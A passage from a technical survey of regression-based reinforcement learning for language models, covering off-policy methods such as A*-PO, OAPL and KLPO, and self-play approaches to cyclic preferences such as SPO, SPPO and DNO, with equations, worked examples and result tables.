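This estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The bias disappears as G grows. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, G has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/s to bring the policy within s of the best reward. The method then needs about 1/√s times fewer gradient steps than the Kimi baseline, but about 1/√s times more completions.

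### A*-PO: storing the estimate before training

A*-PO computes V̂ from eight stored completions per prompt. This stage needs no gradients, so the trainer can run it on fast inference software. A*-PO then draws one new completion per prompt from the current policy and fits that completion's log-ratio to r − V̂. The reference policy stays at π_0, so the stored values remain valid throughout.

Brantley and colleagues used η = 2 to estimate V̂ but η = 1,000 in the regression. With rewards of 0 and 1, using η = 1,000 for both would make V̂ almost exactly 1 whether one of the eight stored answers was correct or all eight were. With η = 2, V̂ is higher for easy prompts than for hard ones. If none of the eight answers is correct, V̂ is 0, and the trainer may drop the prompt.

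The table compares A*-PO with GRPO on the competition mathematics runs described earlier. The training times include A*-PO's first stage.

| Model size | Method | Accuracy on 500 problems | Hours | Memory, % | KL from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GRPO | 58.0 | 15.0 | 42.2 | 0.091 |
| 1.5B | A*-PO | 57.8 | 6.9 | 41.6 | 0.069 |
| 3B | GRPO | 66.0 | 18.3 | 49.8 | 0.102 |
| 3B | A*-PO | 66.2 | 8.8 | 49.3 | 0.082 |
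| 7B | GRPO | 73.2 | 20.2 | 77.8 | 0.172 |
| 7B | A*-PO | 76.2 | 11.0 | 76.6 | 0.078 |

A*-PO took about half as long and stayed closer to the starting model. Accuracy was nearly equal at the two smaller sizes, and the three-point gap at 7 billion parameters is only slightly larger than the sampling error of the difference. GRPO was not at its strongest here because it used groups of two completions, which give no signal when both answers are right or both are wrong.

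The methods again reached similar average accuracy on longer reasoning. Brantley and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 5,000 problems, with a context of 16,384 tokens. Average accuracy over four sets of competition problems rose from 15.2% to 21.6% with A*-PO, 21.0% with GRPO and 21.5% with PPO. The model trained with PPO solved 55.0% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 50.8% for A*-PO and 49.2% for GRPO.

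Brantley and colleagues also prove that A*-PO learns a near-optimal policy from a polynomial number of samples if the starting model has some minimum chance of solving each problem. A*-PO needs less generation, but it uses stored completions only to estimate V, not to train the policy.

### Why old samples are a problem for importance weights

Large training systems usually run an inference engine, which writes completions, and a separate trainer, which computes gradients. To keep both busy, the engine often continues with weights several updates old. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, point out that the two programs can also assign different probabilities to the same text even when their weights are identical, because their numerical code differs. The sampler, π_s, is the distribution from which the completions were actually drawn.

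Estimating a policy gradient requires completions from the current policy π_θ. If they come from another policy π_s, the standard correction multiplies each completion's contribution by the importance weight π_θ(y|x)/π_s(y|x). The corrected estimate is right on average, but the weight is a product over tokens and can vary enormously. Suppose the token ratios are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.001, so that a ratio typically differs from 1 by about 3%. The variance of the whole weight is then 1.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. In the longer case, a handful of completions would dominate almost any batch.

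Weighting each token separately avoids multiplying the weights of all the tokens in a completion, but it does not correct for the earlier text, which the older copy of the model also wrote. Trainers clip the weights, or discard tokens and completions whose weights are too far from 1. This reduces the noise but biases the update.

Regression uses the logarithm of the weight, which is far better behaved. In the case of 10,000 tokens, its standard deviation is only about 3. If the sampler is also the reference policy, the fitting error for a completion is

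e(x,y) = (1/η) ln(π_θ(y|x)/π_s(y|x)) − r(x,y) + V(x).

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows exactly how the two approaches differ. Gradient ascent on the KL-penalised reward, using the sampler's completions, moves the parameters against the average of

(π_θ(y|x)/π_s(y|x)) × e(x,y) × ∇ln π_θ(y|x).

The regression gradient is the same average without the importance weight, up to a constant factor, so the two agree when π_θ = π_s. They also share a solution, because e(x,y) is zero for every completion once the policy reaches the exact step. This solution does not depend on how often each completion appears in the data, as long as the data cover every completion that the policies can produce.

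### When the policy cannot fit the target

This argument fails if no setting of the network's parameters makes every error zero. According to Zhang, maximising the penalised reward then finds the policy with the smallest KL divergence to the exact step, while regression finds the one with the smallest average squared error in log-probability. This average is taken over the data, so it depends on where the completions came from.

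Suppose the network in the three-completion example cannot tell A from B, so it must keep their probabilities at a ratio of 5 to 3 and cannot take the exact step. The best policy for the penalised reward then gives C a probability of 0.50. Regression on completions from the sampler (50% A, 30% B and 20% C) comes close, at 0.51. Regression towards the same target on data from another source, with 20% A, 70% B and 10% C, would give 0.68, because the errors on B would dominate and the network would reduce them by taking probability from A and B together.

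A transformer is flexible enough that this may matter little on its training prompts, but the effect is not guaranteed to be small on other prompts, where the model has to generalise.

### OAPL: training on a lagged sampler

OAPL, short for Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy, takes A*-PO's loss and replaces π_0 with the sampler. It works as follows:

1. The trainer copies its weights to the inference engine.
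2. The engine writes groups of completions, and each group provides an estimate V̂ for its prompt.
3. The trainer fits log-ratios relative to the engine's own probabilities, while the engine keeps writing with the old weights.
4. After L updates, the trainer copies its weights across again and deletes the stored completions.

The loss contains no importance weights or clipping. Using the engine's probabilities as the reference also accounts for numerical differences between the two programs.

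Ritter and colleagues first tested OAPL on competition mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using groups of eight completions and a limit of 16,384 tokens. They set L to 50. The GRPO baseline used importance weights, and its completions came from a policy at most one update old. Over three runs per method, OAPL was more accurate than GRPO on all three benchmarks, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts at each problem. The entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of how varied they are, collapsed during training with GRPO but not with OAPL. OAPL also learned stably with L = 100.

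The programming test allowed a much longer lag. Ritter and colleagues started from the same 14-billion-parameter model as DeepCoder, an open coding model trained with a modified form of GRPO. They generated eight answers per problem, dropped problems with no correct answer, and trained for one pass of about 400 updates without refreshing the data. They then generated new answers to 4,000 problems and made four more passes. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench. OAPL used about 200,000 completions and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if its shorter early completions count as half.

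These results show that training can tolerate a lag of hundreds of updates, but they do not show that regression is the reason. The mathematics test did not include GRPO with an old sampler, so it does not show how GRPO would perform with a lag of 50. OAPL also penalises moving away from each sampler, while the GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, and this alone could explain the difference in entropy. Ritter and colleagues tried four combinations of settings specific to OAPL. For the coding comparison, they chose the best of four checkpoints, and they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%.

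### KLPO: replacing the normaliser with a KL term

Zhang replaces V(x) in a different way. For any current policy π_θ, the baseline that minimises the average squared error on the sampler's completions is

b(x) = (average reward under π_s) + (1/η) × KL(π_s ‖ π_θ).

At the exact step of the three-completion example, this gives 0.90 + 0.243 = 1.143, which is V. The Kimi baseline contains only the first term. With several completions to the same prompt, the trainer can estimate the whole expression by averaging r − (1/η) ln(π_θ/π_s) over the group. The loss is then REBEL's loss over all pairs in the group, up to a constant factor. With a single completion, the estimated baseline cancels the error at every policy, so the loss is always zero and provides no gradient.

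Sampling groups of completions takes a lot of compute when each completion is a long task involving tools. Zhang's method, KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), therefore applies the regression to individual tokens. The reward for a token is its advantage, the amount by which it raises the expected final reward when the sampler generates the rest of the completion. Advantages average zero under the sampler, so the baseline is (1/η) times the KL divergence between two next-token distributions.

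Estimating these advantages would normally take a critic. KLPO uses the final reward R instead and updates each token in the direction

[ R − (1/η) ln(π_θ(token)/π_s(token)) ] × [ ∇ln π_θ(token) − its average over the sampler's next-token distribution ].

The probabilities here are conditional on the text so far. Zhang proves that subtracting this average keeps the expected gradient correct, even when tools return random results, so one completion per prompt is enough.

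The remaining problem is storage. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens at two bytes each, the sampler's full distributions for a completion of 10,000 tokens take up 3 gigabytes. The trainer can instead draw a few extra tokens at each position and store their probabilities, which keeps the gradient correct on average but adds noise. Or it can store only the most probable tokens and treat the rest as a single token. This underestimates the divergence slightly, by the probability of the merged tokens times the divergence within them.

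KLPO can also reuse completions from several old samplers, each with its own reference, but each reference gives a different target. In the three-completion example with the whole-completion loss, the target for C is 0.471 when the reference is the original policy and 0.732 when it is the policy after one exact step. Training on data from both leads to a value between the two, which depends on how much data comes from each. OAPL avoids this conflict by deleting old completions at every refresh.

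Zhang lists large-scale experiments as future work, so it is unknown whether KLPO trains language models well. KLPO's token-by-token target generally differs from the exact step for whole completions.

The four methods combine their baselines with different references and data:

| Method | In place of V(x) | Reference policy | Source of training completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | Average reward of a group | Latest iterate | Latest iterate |
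| A*-PO | V̂ from eight stored completions | π_0 | Current policy |
| OAPL | V̂ from each group | Lagged sampler | Lagged sampler |
| KLPO | KL term at each token | Sampler of each completion | One or more lagged samplers |

### Do these methods work because they are pessimistic?

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, offer another explanation for OAPL's success. They argue that the policy such methods target is more cautious than their formulas suggest, which prevents a few high rewards in stale data from changing the model too much.

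Their argument starts from the baseline. In an ordinary policy gradient, the baseline affects only the noise. In single-completion regression it changes the solution, because a policy cannot raise or lower all its log-probabilities together. Let A(y) be the reward minus the baseline, averaged over groups that contain y, and let ρ(y) = π(y|x)/π_s(y|x). Sakhi and colleagues show that the best policy satisfies

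ln ρ(y) + τ ρ(y) = η A(y),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add to one. If the baseline is V(x), τ is zero and the solution is the exact step. A lower baseline makes τ positive, and the term τρ(y) then holds back the completions that would gain most. The Kimi solution in the three-completion example is such a case, with τ = 0.18. A higher baseline makes τ negative and amplifies the largest gains.

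Sakhi and colleagues prove that estimating V from a finite group makes τ zero or negative. They conclude that OAPL as derived is too aggressive, and that its published version works because it uses two values of η. Ritter and colleagues set η to 1 in V̂ and 1,000 in the regression, which brings the baseline down towards the average reward. Sakhi and colleagues propose a simpler baseline, the average reward minus 1/η, which guarantees that τ is at least 1.

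The proof does not show that OAPL as derived is more aggressive than the exact step. A negative τ makes the policy more aggressive than one proportional to π_s exp(ηA), but A is too small because each completion's reward is included in its own baseline. In the three-completion example, with η = 1 and groups of two, τ is −0.05, and the best policy gives C a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.47 for the exact step.

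The experiments used Qwen3-8B, groups of four and a limit of 4,096 tokens. With a lag of 32 updates, Sakhi and colleagues tried η = 10, 100 and 1,000. Their baseline stayed stable at all three values, while OAPL's entropy collapsed and its reward fell when η was large. Their method also did better as the lag rose to 128 and 256 updates. But these tests used a version of OAPL with a single η, so the results show that this version is fragile and do not conflict with the stable runs that Ritter and colleagues report for the published version.

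A more cautious target cannot explain the collapse at large η either. Suppose a quarter of the sampler's answers to a prompt are correct, and rewards are 0 and 1. At η = 10, the shifted baseline does make the target more cautious, leaving wrong answers about 20% of the probability, compared with 0.01% for the exact step. But at η = 1,000, both targets leave wrong answers almost no probability, as do the targets of both versions of OAPL.

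The size of the individual updates is a more likely cause. For a group with one correct answer in four, the regression at η = 1,000 aims for these log-ratios:

| Baseline | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| V̂ with η = 1,000 (OAPL with a single η) | +1.4 | −999 |
| V̂ with η = 1 (published OAPL) | +643 | −357 |
| Average reward minus 1/η | +751 | −249 |

With a single η, the update consists almost entirely of lowering the probability of wrong answers. Qi and colleagues traced collapse in their experiments to updates of this kind. No one has tested this explanation for OAPL, but limiting the negative updates while keeping the baseline unchanged could test it.

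The table also limits how far the argument about exact solutions applies to OAPL. The ratios ρ average one under the sampler, so no policy can make a quarter of the sampler's answers more than four times as likely on average, which caps their average log-ratio at 1.4. A policy can meet a target of +643 only by memorising a few sampled answers. At this η, the published regression acts mainly as an advantage-weighted policy gradient without importance weights, much like REBEL's first round on Llama-3.

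Sakhi and colleagues did not include REBEL, but its loss would be a useful comparison, because any baseline cancels within a pair and the target is exactly the mirror descent step. If stability depends on how conservative the target is, REBEL should be less stable than the shifted baseline on equally old data.

### Preferences that shift after training

Data can also become outdated because a model's users have different preferences from the people who rated the data. Sahu and Wells designed robust variants of REBEL for this problem. Ordinary REBEL minimises its average squared error over the recorded pairs, while the robust variants minimise the worst average error over all distributions within a chosen distance of the recorded one.

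If KL divergence measures that distance, the worst distribution gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(error/λ), where a smaller λ allows a larger shift. Take four pairs with squared errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5. With λ = 2, the last pair receives 71% of the weight, whereas ordinary REBEL gives it 25%. Training is still a regression, but it puts more weight on the pairs with the largest errors. Sahu and Wells also derive versions for the χ² divergence and the Wasserstein distance. The χ² version needs a one-dimensional search to find the weights, and the Wasserstein version leads to a penalty on the size of a gradient.

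This helps if the badly fitted pairs represent a group of users whose preferences will count for more later. It can do harm if the poor fit comes from faulty rewards, since the faulty pairs then get the most weight. In the KL and χ² versions, the worst case only reweights pairs already in the dataset, so these versions don't protect against completions that the data never contained.

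## Intransitive preferences: training against the model's own answers

REBEL needs a reward for every completion, and these rewards rank the completions to a prompt from best to worst. People's preferences do not always fit such a ranking. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no completion is best, and the trainer has to decide what to train the model towards. One option is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A model can approach such a policy by training on comparisons between its own completions.

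### Why no reward fits a cycle

No reward function can agree with this cycle, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Suppose that A beats B in 80% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 70%. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives A and C the same reward, 0.41 above B's. It predicts that C beats B 60% of the time, but B actually wins 60% of those comparisons. It also predicts a tie between A and C, although C wins 70% of the time.

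Because A and C tie, a small error in the reward model determines whether a policy that maximises reward always answers A or always answers C. A loses to C 70% of the time, and C loses to B 60% of the time. A KL penalty towards a uniform starting policy avoids this choice, but keeps A and C equally likely at every step size. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar cycle to prove that neither DPO nor a reward model followed by reinforcement learning reliably finds the policy that is hardest to beat.

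### Where cycles come from

A group of raters can have cyclic preferences even if each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the completions A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

A single person's preferences can be circular too. In 1954, Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The group preferred the first partner to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. Seventeen of the students had circular preferences themselves. The group totals alone show that some did, because a consistent person can hold at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. Sixty-two consistent students could have cast at most 124 votes for the three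 majority preferences, but the group cast 129. By the same reasoning, the 80%, 60% and 70% in the example require at least a tenth of raters to have circular preferences.

The evidence from language models is less direct. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, cite a 2023 result by Munos and colleagues, in which a model that compared two completions directly predicted preferences more accurately than a Bradley-Terry reward model. Cycles could explain this, but a model that sees both texts at once may also judge them better. Gao and colleagues point to frequent disagreement among the people who label fine-tuning data. Disagreement doesn't imply cycles, because a Bradley-Terry model with small reward gaps also predicts a lot of it. Neither argument shows how often a person or a model judge has cyclic preferences among real completions,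 so the practical size of the problem remains uncertain.

### The preference game

A preference model takes a prompt and two completions and gives the probability that the first is preferred. It can be a trained network or a language model that a trainer asks to compare two texts. Gao and colleagues convert this probability to a score between −1 and 1,

ℓ(x,y,y') = 2 P(y preferred to y') − 1.

Swapping the two completions changes the sign of the score, and a completion scores 0 against itself. In the example, A scores 0.6 against B, B scores 0.2 against C, and C scores 0.4 against A.

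Two policies can then play a game in which each draws a completion to the same prompt, and the first policy receives the score while the second receives its negative. A minimax winner is a policy that maximises its average score against its strongest opponent. Because the game is symmetric, that score is 0, so no opponent beats a minimax winner more than half the time.

To find the minimax winner in the example, look for probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C that tie with every completion:

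- Against A: 0.4 p_C = 0.6 p_B.
- Against B: 0.6 p_A = 0.2 p_C.
- Against C: 0.2 p_B = 0.4 p_A.

B must therefore be twice as likely as A, and C three times as likely as A, which gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A has the lowest probability even though it has the biggest win. Because A beats B so heavily, a small probability of A is enough to stop an opponent from gaining by playing B.

The duality gap measures how far a policy π is from being a minimax winner. It is the best score any opponent can achieve against π minus the worst score π can receive. These two scores are negatives of each other, so the gap is twice the best opponent's score. It ranges from 0 to 2.

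| Policy | Strongest opponent | Opponent's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 70% | 0.80 |
| Always B | A | 80% | 1.20 |
| Always C | B | 60% | 0.40 |
| A and C, half each | C | 60% | 0.40 |
| A, B and C, a third each | A or C | 53% | 0.13 |
| 1/6 A, 1/3 B, 1/2 C | None | 50% | 0 |

A minimax winner always exists when the trainer can mix policies. If a reward function explains the preferences, the policy that maximises it is a minimax winner, so ordinary reward maximisation is a special case of the game.

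### Why one policy can play both sides

The standard way to solve such a game is to train two policies against each other. This is often unstable, and for language models it requires keeping two large networks in memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough, and call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

Suppose the two players hold policies π_t and π'_t and update them with the same deterministic algorithm. The first player's reward for completion y is its average score against π'_t. The second player's reward for y is its average score against π_t, because swapping the players only changes the sign. If the two policies are identical, both players face the same rewards and make the same update, so their next policies are identical too. Players that start with the same policy therefore never differ, and the trainer can store just one. Its reward is

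r_t(x,y) = average of ℓ(x,y,y'') over completions y'' drawn from π_t.

This reward changes at every iteration, because the opponent improves along with the policy.

This approaches a minimax winner because mirror descent limits how well any challenger π can score against the average of the iterates π_1 to π_T. That score is the average of π's scores against each iterate. Since each iterate scores 0 against itself, it is also how much more π would have scored than the iterates per iteration, which is called the average regret. With a suitable step size, mirror descent keeps this regret below a constant times √(ln|Y|/T) against every challenger, even though the reward keeps changing. The duality gap is at most twice the average regret, so it shrinks to zero as T grows. Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, close to 1/T, when one option beats all the others by a clear margin.

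A trainer can sample several completions for a prompt, compare them with the preference model, and use each completion's average score against the others as its reward. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then use these rewards to update the policy.

### SPO's control experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. They compared it with a reward model that they kept retraining on fresh comparisons, and both methods used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm on each task.

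The choice problem had three options and three groups of raters, whose pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly for a range of group sizes. The reward-model method always ended up choosing a single option.

For a harder cycle, they used a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface, which they divided into wedges. A run lost to any run that ended in the next wedge around the circle, and within a wedge the judge preferred runs that ended further out. No direction is best, so the minimax winner spreads its runs evenly around a circle. Over the course of training, SPO's robot swept out full circles at a radius of about 10.

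They also tested preferences without cycles:

- When the judge always preferred the run with the higher true reward, SPO learned as fast as the reward-model method or faster. This conflicts with the idea that self-play wastes data when a reward would do.
- When they flipped some of the judge's answers at random, SPO matched the reward-model method on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out random errors, whereas SPO passes them straight to the policy.
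- When they asked for high reward early in a run but limited reward in its last quarter, SPO learned to change its behaviour partway through, and the reward-model method often failed to.

The last result is weak evidence about language models. The reward model in this test scored each moment of a run separately, so it could not represent a rule that depends on when the reward arrives. Reward models for text usually score the whole completion, which removes this limitation.

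### REBEL with a preference model

Gao and colleagues use REBEL as the learning algorithm inside SPO. In addition to REBEL's usual pair, y from π_t and y' from μ, the trainer draws a third completion y'' from π_t to serve as a common opponent. The policy then minimises the average of

[ (1/η) ( ln(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − ln(π_θ(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x)) ) − (ℓ(x,y,y'') − ℓ(x,y',y'')) ]².

The reward gap is now the difference between two scores against the same opponent. In the example, if y = A, y' = B and π_t gives each completion a probability of one third, the target depends on which y'' is drawn. If y'' is C, A scores −0.4 and B scores 0.2, so the target is −0.6 and favours B. If y'' is A or B, the target is 0.6 and favours A. The average target is 0.2. As in REFUEL, the regression averages out this noise, so with enough data the policy learns the correct gap between A's and B's average scores against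 π_t.

A human rater supplies only a winner, not a probability. Let o(y,y'') be 1 if the rater prefers y to y'' and 0 otherwise. Since ℓ equals twice the probability of winning minus 1, the target becomes

2 [ o(y,y'') − o(y',y'') ],

which can only be −2, 0 or 2. Gao and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, which has the same effect as halving η. The average is still right, but the individual targets are much noisier than the ones that a preference model provides.

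### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Theorem 2 extends the guarantee for ordinary REBEL to this game. Let ε limit the mean squared error in fitting the gaps between average scores, and let A again limit the size of the fitted advantages. With a suitable step size and a uniform starting policy, the average of all T policies has a duality gap of at most

4A √(ln|Y|/T) + 2 √(10 C ε).

The proof applies the earlier argument to every possible challenger, whereas Theorem 1 involves only one comparison policy. The concentrability coefficient C is therefore the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all policies π. A policy that always gives μ's least likely completion reaches this maximum, so C equals 1 divided by μ's smallest probability. At least one of the |Y| completions has probability at most 1/|Y|, so C is at least |Y|.

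With three completions and a uniform μ, C is 3, so the second term is 0.35 when ε is 0.001. For summaries of 53 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, C is at least 10²⁴⁹. The duality gap cannot exceed 2, so the bound would be informative only if ε were below about 10⁻²⁵⁰. Gao and colleagues conjecture that allowing general preferences requires wide coverage, and they cite work on games in which covering a single good policy is provably not enough.

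An intermediate step in the proof is more useful because it bounds each challenger's score in terms of that challenger's own coefficient. Suppose a challenger never makes any completion more than 10 times as likely as μ does. With ε = 0.001 and enough iterations, its score is at most about 0.32, so it wins at most 66% of the time. This is a meaningful guarantee for a trainer who cares only about challengers that resemble the data.

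The theorem also covers only the average policy. To use that policy, a developer would have to keep all T models and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the models' parameters would not give the same distribution. Gao and colleagues ran no experiment with a preference model, so the evidence for self-play on language models comes from related methods.

### SPPO: a constant in place of the normaliser

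Wu, Sun and colleagues developed a method with almost the same name, Self-Play Preference Optimization for language models, or SPPO. It fits one completion at a time. For each prompt, the model writes K completions and a preference model compares them. Let w(y) be the fraction of comparisons that y wins. SPPO minimises the average of

[ ln(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − η (w(y) − ½) ]².

A completion that wins 90% of the time has a target log-ratio of 0.4η, and one that wins half the time should keep its old probability.

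The exact mirror descent step would subtract ln Z(x) from ηw(y), but SPPO subtracts η/2. A policy's average win rate against itself is always exactly one half, so SPPO uses the same baseline as the Kimi loss without having to estimate it. As with Kimi, this makes the update slightly more cautious than the exact step. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so η/2 differs from ln Z(x) by at most η²/8. Wu, Sun and colleagues give a weaker justification for the constant. They suppose that each comparison is equally likely to go either way, but over many comparisons every completion would then win half, and the policy would have nothing to learn.

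They also prove that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks as 1/√T. The proof assumes the true normaliser and a policy that can fit the exact step, but their experiments used the constant in place of the normaliser.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* argues for SPPO's loss over a pairwise one because fitting only the gap between two log-ratios, as DPO and IPO do, can let the probabilities of both completions fall. SPPO sets a positive target for the winner's log-ratio and a negative one for the loser's. This is an advantage when the data contain one pair per prompt. But if REBEL could fit every pair, the gaps would also determine the individual log-ratios.

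### DNO: from win-rate gaps back to DPO

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), by Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), keeps the pairs but replaces squared error with cross-entropy. It uses the averaged loss from online DPO, with gaps in average win rate against π_t in place of reward gaps. In theory, DNO and REBEL therefore have the same kind of target.

The practical version of DNO is closer to ordinary iterative DPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 adds another. GPT-4 then ranks them all, and the trainer keeps only pairs with a large difference in rank and applies the DPO loss with π_t as the reference policy. This treats the better answer as certain to win, although a win-rate gap can't exceed 1, so its sigmoid is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Rosset and colleagues compensate by rescaling the penalty and discarding close pairs. The loss has no finite minimum, as in iterative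 DPO with win-or-lose labels.

The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with REBEL's best result from a scalar reward model for comparison.

| Method | Starting model | Judge used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | 28.5 |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | 38.8 |
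| DNO | Orca-2.5, 7 billion parameters | GPT-4 | 33 |
| REBEL, scalar reward | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 50.0 |

DNO raised its model's win rate from 7% to 33%. SPPO improved both of its models by more than 11 points, using about 60,000 prompts and no answers from a stronger model. Wu, Sun and colleagues report that SPPO beat iterative DPO and IPO on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and a set of knowledge and reasoning tests.

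REBEL has the highest score even though a scalar reward cannot represent cycles. However, its reward model, ArmoRM, has 20 times as many parameters as PairRM, so the result does not show that preference models are unnecessary. DNO's score is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 supplied both the judgements and some of the answers in training. The model may have learned GPT-4's style, which could raise its score in a comparison with GPT-4-Turbo. A win rate against any one fixed opponent cannot show that a policy is close to a minimax winner, since that would require a search for opponents that beat it.

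### Why the latest policy can go round in circles

Rosset and colleagues point out that each exact step produces a policy that beats the one before it. With cyclic preferences, a sequence of such steps can return to its starting policy. The table shows exact self-play steps in the three-completion example, starting from a uniform policy, with preference scores as rewards and η = 5.

| Policy | A | B | C |
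|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After 4 steps | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.902 |
| After 9 steps | 0.015 | 0.915 | 0.070 |
| After 12 steps | 0.969 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Average of all 13 policies | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.408 |
| Minimax winner | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

The policy after 9 steps beats the policy after 4 steps in 58% of comparisons, and the policy after 12 steps beats the policy after 9 in 75%, but the policy after 4 steps beats the policy after 12 in 65%. An opponent that always answers C beats the latest policy in 69% of comparisons, while no opponent beats the average policy in more than 53%. The robot that swept out circles during SPO's training showed the same behaviour.

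Smaller steps slow the drift but do not reverse it. In this example, the minimax winner ties with every policy, so its average reward is always 0. Each exact step therefore changes its KL divergence from the current policy by ln Z. The current policy's average reward is also 0, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least 1 and the divergence never decreases.

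A penalty towards the starting model π_0 can stop the drift. Rosset and colleagues describe how Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, does this. Before each step, Nash-MD mixes the current policy with π_0 by multiplying powers of their probabilities, then draws the opponent from this mixture. The pull towards π_0 is proportional to η, whereas the outward drift is roughly proportional to η², so the pull is stronger than the drift when the steps are small enough. The guarantee then applies to the last policy, and the developer needs to keep only one model. RSPO, a later extension of SPPO, also adds such a penalty to self-play.

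The drawback is that the KL penalty slightly changes the goal. With a uniform π_0 and a penalty of weight 0.1, the equilibrium policy in the example has probabilities of about 0.22, 0.26 and 0.51. The best opponent beats this equilibrium policy 52% of the time. A stronger penalty would move the equilibrium closer to π_0.

Swamy and colleagues mention optimistic mirror descent as another remedy. It bases each step on a forecast of the next reward, which counteracts overshooting. Many developers test the saved policies on validation prompts and keep the best one. This works if one of the policies does well against a wide range of opponents. When preferences are cyclic, there may be no such policy.

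### Letting one policy answer first

Stackelberg learning, proposed in December 2025, has the players take turns. A leader policy answers the prompt, and a follower policy sees that answer before writing its own. In the example, the follower would reply to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The leader does best with C, which loses only 60% of the time. Randomising doesn't help the leader, because the follower sees the leader's actual answer.

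The leader's policy is therefore easy to use, since it gives the single answer that is hardest to beat. The follower is also useful after training, because it has learned to improve on an answer it is shown. But when preferences are cyclic, a follower that keeps revising its own answers can go in circles, in the example from C to B to A and back to C.

### Is a minimax winner the right goal?

Swamy and colleagues motivate the minimax winner with the example of a population split evenly between two answers. A reward model fitted to noisy data will score one answer slightly higher, and a policy that maximises this reward will always give that answer, which leaves half the population dissatisfied. They argue that a minimax winner avoids consistently disappointing a large group.

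The minimax winner spreads its probability across answers when majorities form a cycle, but disagreement among raters isn't enough to make it do so. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B. If exactly half the raters prefer A, every policy ties with every other, so always answering A is as much a minimax winner as an even mixture. If 51% prefer A, always answering A is the only minimax winner, and the other 49% never get the answer they prefer.

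The preference game also ignores how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, so a slight preference among 51% of raters outweighs a strong preference among the rest. A reward model fitted to the same choices has no direct information about strength of preference either. A trainer could collect ratings of strength and build them into a reward, but the preference game has no way to use them.

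One argument for the minimax winner comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. If two groups of raters have the same minimax winner, merging their data does not change it, which is useful to developers who combine preference datasets. Swamy and colleagues note that rules that always select a single option cannot satisfy all such consistency requirements at once.

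Whether randomising makes sense depends on what caused the cycle. If a model judge prefers longer answers in some comparisons and more confident ones in others, the resulting cycle reflects faults in the judge, and a minimax winner would reproduce those faults in its mixture of answers. If the cycle comes from pooling groups with different but consistent tastes, a developer who knows which group a user belongs to can train on that group's preferences alone, which an ordinary reward can represent because they contain no cycle.
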